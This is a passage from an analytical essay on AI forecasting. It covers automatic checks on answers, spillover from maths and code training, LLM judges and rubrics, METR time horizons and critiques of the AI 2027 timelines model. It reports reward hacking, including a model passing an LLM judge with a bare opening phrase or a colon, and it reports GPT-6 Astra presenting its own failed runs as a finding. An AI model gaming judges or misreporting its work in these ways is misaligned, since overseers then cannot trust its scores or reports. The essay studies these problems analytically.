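The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* combines these limits into a more serious objection than a text shortage alone. It argues that growth in training compute will slow to a third or a quarter of its present pace after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. Scaling that takes about six years at the present pace would then take 20 to 25. Repetition, rephrasing and reinforcement learning all make up for missing text by using more compute, so a compute shortage at the same time would make them harder to use.

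A forecaster can divide the stock of an input by demand to get the date when growth has to stop, but only if the input is truly fixed. If it has substitutes, the calculation gives only the date when developers have to start paying for them, and the forecaster also needs to know how fast the price rises with the amount required and how much developers are willing to spend. Public text has turned out to have cheap substitutes for many purposes, though this is less clear for work that no program can check. Supplies of chips and power can expand at a price, but only after years of construction, so these limits matter much more to a forecast for 2029 than to one for 2040.

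## Tasks with no automatic check on the answer

Proof checkers and code tests can mark millions of attempts without anyone reading them. Most paid work has no such check. A forecaster who extrapolates RLVR to a milestone such as AI that replaces scientists therefore has to support the reach premise by explaining how gains in mathematics and code will reach the rest of a scientist's job.

### What makes a field ungrounded

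A field is ungrounded if no program can quickly and cheaply separate good work from bad, and keep doing so while a developer trains a model to score well on it. Many plausible checks fail the last condition. For example, longer school essays tend to be better, so a program that counts words would rank a class of pupils fairly well, but a model trained to maximize word count would just write long essays.

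A task can have a right answer and still have no automatic check. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner contrasts a chemistry question with a poem. Whether a particular reaction will produce a substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A program can often check immediately whether a poem fits certain constraints, even though the task has no single right answer.

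Four separate difficulties can stand in the way of an automatic check. People may not agree on a standard, as when two editors want opposite changes to the same chapter. Experts may agree on what is good but be unable to write the rule down. The result may take years to appear, or the test may need the physical world. Most jobs combine several of these:

| Job | No agreed standard | Only experts can judge | Result takes years | Test needs the physical world |
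|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | No | No, if the proof is in a formal language | No | No |
| Choosing a research question | Partly | Yes | Often | In laboratory sciences |
| Running a company | Partly, since owners, staff and customers want different things | Partly | Often | Usually |
| Treating a patient | Sometimes, as when a longer life means more pain | Mostly | Days for an infection, years for many cancers | Yes |

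The distinction matters to a forecaster because the remedies differ. If only experts can judge the answers, the obstacle is mostly money. Suppose a developer wants lawyers to mark eight attempts at each of 100,000 legal problems, and each attempt takes half an hour to mark at $100 an hour. The marking would take 400,000 hours, or about a year's work for 200 lawyers, and cost $40 million. A leading developer can afford that, though Toner points out that human marking also slows training, and the model's later attempts will need marking too.

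Physical tests are expensive, but laboratories can run many at once. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that OpenAI had 322 proteins made from designs shaped by GPT-6.2, and that 35 attached to their targets. Each test gave a clear result, but 322 results are very few by the standards of RLVR.

Delay is harder to overcome by spending more. If a business strategy takes five years to prove itself, a thousand companies trying it in parallel still need five years, and a forecast made in 2026 for 2030 leaves no time for one full trial. Developers can train on old records or early signs of success instead, but then they are rewarding the sign rather than the result. Where people want different things, more money or time won't produce a common standard, so the practical answer is to let each customer decide, as freelance clients already do.

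Even a task with a good check can be hard to train on. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the host Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI had been slow to learn to use websites, even though it is easy to check whether an order has shipped. He attributes this to a lack of "grindability". A developer can make hundreds of identical copies of a software project and have a model attempt the same change in each, so any difference in the result comes from what the model did. Online shops and financial markets don't allow this kind of repetition, because a shop blocks a thousand simultaneous test purchases and a market changes every day.

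### Two questions about reach

Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far improvement in the graded fields spills over into everything else. She argues that rapid progress can continue only if at least one of the answers is quite favourable to developers.

A sceptic's case holds only if both answers are bad for progress. Few fields may turn out to be gradable, but that won't matter much if training on proofs also makes a model better at legal work. If skills don't carry over between fields, developers can still build checks field by field, at the costs discussed in the last section. Toner's guess was that automatic grading would reach some new fields, though only a small share of the work people want done, and that skills would carry over well enough for a small hand-made set of examples to be sufficient in many others.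 She didn't know how small. It might take one set for "manage an online business", or separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and summarising the day.

### Spillover from mathematics and code

Experimenters first noticed spillover in pretraining. Toner cites a 2022 comparison in which models trained on code beat text models at reasoning problems written in ordinary language, but the models also differed in other ways. Aryabumi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), pretraining models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with text alone, the best mixture raised scores on natural-language reasoning by 8.2% and on general knowledge by 4.2%, both in relative terms, and its win rate in comparisons of generated text rose by 6.6%. These gains were much smaller than the gain in coding performance,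 which rose twelvefold.

Whether a reasoning model's gains carry over to other fields seems to depend as much on the training method as on the subject. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields. Because these models had different training histories, the team then trained a single 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, in two ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the version trained to imitate written solutions often lost general skills.

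*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) examined whether reinforcement learning in one field improves performance in others, using 92,000 training problems from six fields. Models improved in mathematics, code and science, which are all common in pretraining text, even when they practised on other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables are rarer in that text, and models needed practice on those tasks to make real progress. This fits the evidence that RLVR mostly strengthens what a model learned in pretraining, and it suggests that gains would carry over least to work that people seldom write about.

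All of these models were small by 2026 standards. A more serious limitation is that almost all the tests had answers a program could mark, because researchers use automatic marking to keep such experiments cheap. The results show gains carrying over from one automatically marked field to another. None of the experiments tested whether a model trained only on proofs and code gives better legal advice in the opinion of lawyers, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

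Progress is uneven even across fields where answers can be checked automatically. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the software version it scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, although OpenAI's model had the higher overall score. If skill at checkable tasks transferred easily between fields, the leader in one of these fields would usually lead in the other, unless the companies had trained for them very differently.

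A wider survey is more encouraging. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations by workers of AI performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that performance was high and improving across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges in a few. Strong spillover would produce this pattern, but so would training directly on many kinds of office work, and an outside survey can't separate the two.

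### Replacing the check with a judge

Toner's other route is to extend grading, and the most flexible way is to use a language model as the judge, since it can grade nearly anything. It may even be able to judge work it couldn't produce, just as a person with no talent for design can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. But its grades may not match what the developer cares about, so Toner treats its usefulness as something to test separately for each type of problem.

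A *rubric* makes the judge's job easier by breaking quality into a list of criteria. An expert or a model writes the list for each task and gives each criterion a weight, the judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the patient to go to hospital, 3 for naming the likely cause, and 1 each for using plain language and asking a follow-up question. An answer that tells the patient in plain language to go to hospital, but names the wrong cause and asks no follow-up question, gets a reward of 6/10. This reward replaces the 1 or 0 from an automatic check, and the rest of the training can stay the same.

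*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reports that training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% over training with a judge that gave one overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a model to apply its rubrics, so the same errors may go unnoticed in both training and testing.

Once all of a model's answers meet every criterion in a fixed rubric, they get the same reward, even if some are much better in ways the rubric doesn't list. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* describes *dynamic rubrics*, which gain new criteria during training based on differences between the model's own answers. The company says these worked better than fixed lists written by people and reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the work well.

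Reward hacking can be very crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a model judge compared answers with a reference solution. The model in training learned to write only a short opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge marked these replies correct. In later tests, even a single colon sometimes passed.

Subtler failures follow a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as the true standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then selected answers by the small judges' scores. When a system picked the best of several answers, the gain in true quality followed

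R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has pushed the answers away from the model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, falls to 0.75 when d is 3, and is gone when d is 4. The judge's own score keeps rising well past the peak. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve with the same hump, and larger judges allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

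A weak judge is worse for a single-driver forecast than an ordinary ceiling, because reward could keep rising smoothly while the work itself deteriorates. The regularity premise would then seem to hold because the forecaster was measuring the wrong quantity. With an exact check, extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains, but the score still measures what it did before.

Writing seems to have this problem. Sanderson suggests that models can tell a B-grade essay from an A-grade one but can't tell an A-grade essay from something people would choose to read, and may even prefer the duller of those two. Patel adds that a program can still work when one of its functions is badly written, while every sentence of an essay is part of the product. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what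 an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is a reviewer's impression, not an experimental result, but it is the fault one would expect from heavy training against model judges.

Judges do work for some tasks. Patel describes how DeepSeek trained a model to mark proofs written in ordinary language, with another model checking that the marker's criticisms were sound. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. Coding models have also learned to write tidier code, which Patel takes as a sign that companies already use judges to assess taste. Both cases are close to a firm standard, since whether a proof has a gap is a matter of fact and tidy code must still run. They are weaker evidence for fields that have no such standard.

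### Evidence from paid work

The best evidence on reach comes from giving models whole projects and having people grade the results. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture and video. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's.

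In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable results on 2.5% of the projects, which Scale AI cited as evidence that progress was lagging wherever checks are weak or slow. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Applied to all 240 projects, the best rate rose from 6 acceptable results to 99 in thirteen months, so whatever held agents back on these projects in 2025 was not a lasting barrier.

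The index is less informative about why they improved. Developers may have trained on similar projects, so the rise need not be spillover from mathematics and code. A program can also detect some of the early kinds of failure. In 2025, about 36% of the failed projects were incomplete or malformed, while about 46% fell below a professional standard. Because each project either passes or fails, a modest improvement can turn many near misses into passes at once.

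The commercial value changes abruptly too. Suppose a project takes a professional 25 hours, and a client spends two hours checking the AI's version and hires the professional if it fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the project takes 26.4 hours of human work on average, so trying the AI wastes time. At 41.3%, the average is 16.7 hours, a saving of about a third. Most of the remaining hours come from failures, but the client still has to check every result unless they can trust it unseen.

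Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no help. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

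They still count a 65% score as a failed task because an editor would have sent the work back, and the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graphic, while the human designer drew a simple chart. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

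*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, in the next round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when models are used as judges.

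The 17-point gap between models with nearly equal benchmark scores matters to anyone who uses a benchmark to date a milestone, and so does the difference between meeting 82% of the criteria and finishing the job. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in about 14% of attempts. The actual rate was zero, which suggests that the misses were not random and that the models consistently failed some criteria.

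Epoch's test covers one small research organisation that sets its own standard, so it can't measure how much of the economy AI could handle, but it is good at showing which parts of a job still need people. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Freelance projects come with a written brief and a definite product, while much of Epoch's work is deciding what the product should be. That probably explains most of the difference between 41.3% and zero. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion from using the model, calling it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps that are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

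### What a proof checker leaves out

Mathematical proofs can be checked automatically, but the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is more to mathematics than proof. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking, guess the answers and invent the definitions that make the questions possible, and a proof checker tests none of this. Sanderson imagines an AI that extends Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, for ten years without supervision. Every theorem it added would be correct, but someone would still have to find out whether any of them were interesting.

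Patel suggests that judging the worth of a concept can take a hundred years, and Sanderson supports this with the history of group theory, the study of symmetry. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the fourth-degree method depended on symmetry. Rearranging the four letters in (a + b)(c + d) produces only three different values, which lets a mathematician reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. To do the same for the fifth degree, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, but none exists.

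A training process that rewarded solved problems would have given Évariste Galois very little for his work on symmetry. Lagrange had found a promising way to look for a general formula for fifth-degree equations, but he didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. Galois then developed the idea of symmetry much further, but the problem he was working on already had its answer, his papers were unclear, and reviewers rejected them. He died in 1832. Joseph Liouville announced the value of the papers in 1843 and published them in 1846, and Camille Jordan gave the theory a recognisably modern form in an 1870 treatise. Particle physicists used it in the twentieth century.

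This is an extreme case, and Sanderson himself points out that physicists, by contrast, quickly saw that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory. The case is also weaker evidence about machines than it may seem, because neither Galois nor Lagrange had a reliable check, so people evidently develop a sense for good ideas from some weaker signal. Sanderson wonders whether a program could reward the brevity of the concepts a proof needs, as a rough stand-in for elegance, though he doesn't think it would be easy.

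The stronger reply is that much valuable mathematics doesn't need new concepts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the two men attribute the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and the solution of an Erdős problem about primitive sets, to connections between existing ideas. A system that knows every field can look for such connections everywhere at once, and Sanderson expected many more within three years. He also described three ways in which the Riemann hypothesis might be solved: through such a connection, through a whole new theory, or through an enormously long argument that needs no new theory. The proof that has since appeared is very long, but its length doesn't show which kind it is, because a formal proof spells out every step that a mathematician would skip.

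How much Ord's point delays a forecast therefore depends on the milestone. AI can settle open questions that people have already posed without a sense of which questions matter, and in much of mathematics it already does. To replace the best researchers, it would need that sense, because choosing the question is a large part of what they do. AI still lacks other research skills too. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

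## Long tasks and the time-horizon trend

A research project can take months, and one unnoticed mistake in the first week can spoil everything built on it. A sceptic can therefore accept that models do short tasks well, even hard ones, and still doubt that they will manage long ones. Forecasters answer this doubt by measuring the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, and extrapolating it.

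### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, gave the simplest mathematical version of this doubt. His argument concerns *autoregressive* models, which write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and the model can't correct the error later. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

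At 99% reliability per step, a model gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Better training lowers the error rate per step, but the chance of success still shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed", a claim that *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* disputes.

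Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. If a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the model completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

Errors are easiest to catch when a program reports them. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann hypothesis proof had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could repair, about one attempt in 24 million would have produced a correct proof. A checker therefore makes very long chains of reasoning possible. The argument that errors compound is stronger for something like a business plan, where a wrong assumption may go unnoticed until the money is gone.

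The same algebra also gives optimists an argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to find H, the number of steps a model completes with probability s when its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% per step, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% would raise the score on a test of single steps by half a percentage point, although it doubles the length of task the model can do.

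The team then tested how models behave on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% within 15 turns.

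The models' error rate also rose as they went on. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. This was true of larger models too. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 also writes one token at a time, so developers fixed this without abandoning autoregressive models. Adding numbers is very different from running a project, though, because each step is the same and the plan is given.

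### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include picking out which of four files is a script, which takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30, which takes eight hours.

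Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the team rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time instead. Each AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it act) then tried every task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

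Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is 0.86. An agent would then succeed at just over a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 12% of tasks ten times as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because it wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, as when someone debugs a system and each repair exposes a new fault.

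### Half-lives

Toby Ord noticed that METR's data resembled radioactive decay, and in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

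The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model's 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so at the old seven-month doubling time, agents that could do a task with 50% reliability would need about four more years to reach 99%.

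Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But neither ErnestScribbler's kind of check on the horizons nor a better-fitting curve can establish whether he is right.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler re-estimated how long humans take to complete the tasks used to calculate the horizons. New estimates can shift the curve, but they can't explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer.

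An agent's failure rate can differ between tasks of the same length. Suppose the rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of each length and ten hours on the other half. The agent then succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 7% at eight hours, so the agent seems to become less likely to fail as it works, even though its failure rate never changes during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR fits, unless they are unusually steep, are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise during a task.

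An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. Repeated attempts can distinguish these cases, because two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

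Using such repeats, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models in METR's original data. The result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. This matters for forecasts because the curves diverge on long tasks. At ten times an agent's horizon, Ord's half-life model gives a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 12% on the curve above.

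### The November 2026 figures

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months.

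The trend shows how fast horizons are growing but not why. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, already put growth at about tenfold a year and attributed it to reinforcement learning. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

METR also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Its older tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Planned Obsolescence reported that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks, and because the time humans need for many of the longest ones had only been estimated. Better measurements are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper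 bound AI*, getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

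### From a horizon to a date

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings (log₂(167/27)). Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. The 80% rows below assume that horizons at that success rate are a fifth as long, which adds 2.3 doublings.

| Horizon | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
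| One month, 80% success | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) |
| One year, 50% success | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| One year, 80% success | 31 months (June 2029) | 60 months (November 2031) |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in mid-2029. They noted that this could happen in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

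Errors in the horizon itself matter less than they might seem to from the table. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which equals about four months of growth at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even the twelvefold interval for Opus 4.6 equals only 13 months of growth.

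A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using computer interfaces. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. At METR's pace, gaps of that size correspond to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the delay is longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

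This is a serious challenge to the reach premise, but the comparison has weaknesses. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index rather than measuring them directly. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no model can reach 80% success at any length.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

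The best-known forecast built on time horizons accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. The forecast estimated when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the group's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon.

That method starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to the doubling time staying constant and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Nikola Jurkovic then chose 1.5 months as the horizon that would mark a superhuman coder, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Finally, the model shortened the time to reach that horizon to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

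titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objects most strongly to the faster curve. The doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and even an infinite number of them add up to only 4.5/0.1, or 45, months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, whatever horizon it starts from. Leaving out the allowance for faster research, the waits are:

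| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 238 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's time-horizon requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on the faster curve this changes the date by only eight months. The date depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model treated that 10% as exactly known, and titotal complains that nobody had justified it. At 5%, the curve would take 90 months to reach infinity instead of 45.

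titotal also disputes the reasons for expecting a faster curve. One was that developers were releasing models sooner after training, but titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that METR's trend had recently sped up. That fits a permanent move to a faster exponential, or a temporary boost, as well as it fits doublings that keep getting shorter.

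Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, conceded several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended its general shape, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a forecaster should include important factors even without good data on them. Their revised model had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

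The reply is persuasive that the curve must eventually bend upwards if an AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, is possible, because such an AI would have no finite horizon. But this gives no reason to choose 10% or to start the bend in 2025. On the model's central settings, the faster curve implied a doubling time of about 2.5 months by November 2026, and METR measured 3.6 months. Progress did speed up compared with the seven-month trend, but by less than that curve implied.

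### Changing the anchor

The group's later model has a new milestone, the *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. He also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

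If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months. No measurement required that change, though Kokotajlo may well have been right to learn from using the model. But when the requirement changes with the forecaster's impressions, the forecast depends on those impressions more than its trend line suggests.

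By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, rather than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up.

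Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder needs an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the requirement were 32, the figure in the group's full model, the date would be less than four months later. In this respect uplift is an improvement on time horizons, where plausible requirements ranged from weeks to years of work.

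The present uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff found an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by about a year, to May 2029, while starting from 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

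The third anchor is revenue, which is useful because companies measure it. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, so it is an indirect sign of how much coding AI can take over.

Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that all three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, but it is weaker than agreement between three independent forecasts because the same people chose the inputs and used the same underlying model. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), this time because of evidence about AI's contribution to research.

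### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it loses whatever it works out during a task unless someone saves that as text for it to read later. Sceptics see this as a separate bottleneck. Longer time horizons wouldn't show that developers had removed it, because METR starts each attempt afresh. A model could reach a one-year horizon and still be no better at its hundredth task for an employer than at its first.

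METR has some evidence of how much faster people work when they know a project. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knew the project. The sample was small, and the agents dated from early 2025.

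At the current pace of doubling, agents would close a 5- to 18-fold gap in 8 to 15 months. If their horizons keep growing at that rate on familiar work, the gap is a delay rather than a bottleneck. The forecast date would slip much further only if experience mattered more on longer jobs. It may well, since someone who has spent five years on a project knows why earlier attempts failed, and often nobody has written that down.

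Optimists reply that a long enough task includes learning the job. Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month horizon partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. An agent that could handle a month's work might therefore pick up the necessary context as a new employee does. Agents had also become better at learning within a task. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the 31 failures the team examined for a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 for o1.

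Saved notes could carry such lessons from one task to the next, and every copy of the model could read them. But a model can have the right information and still use it badly, as Fable 5.1's cluttered graphic for Epoch AI showed. A more direct test would give an agent a long series of related jobs from one employer, with corrections after each, and compare its rate of improvement with a new employee's.

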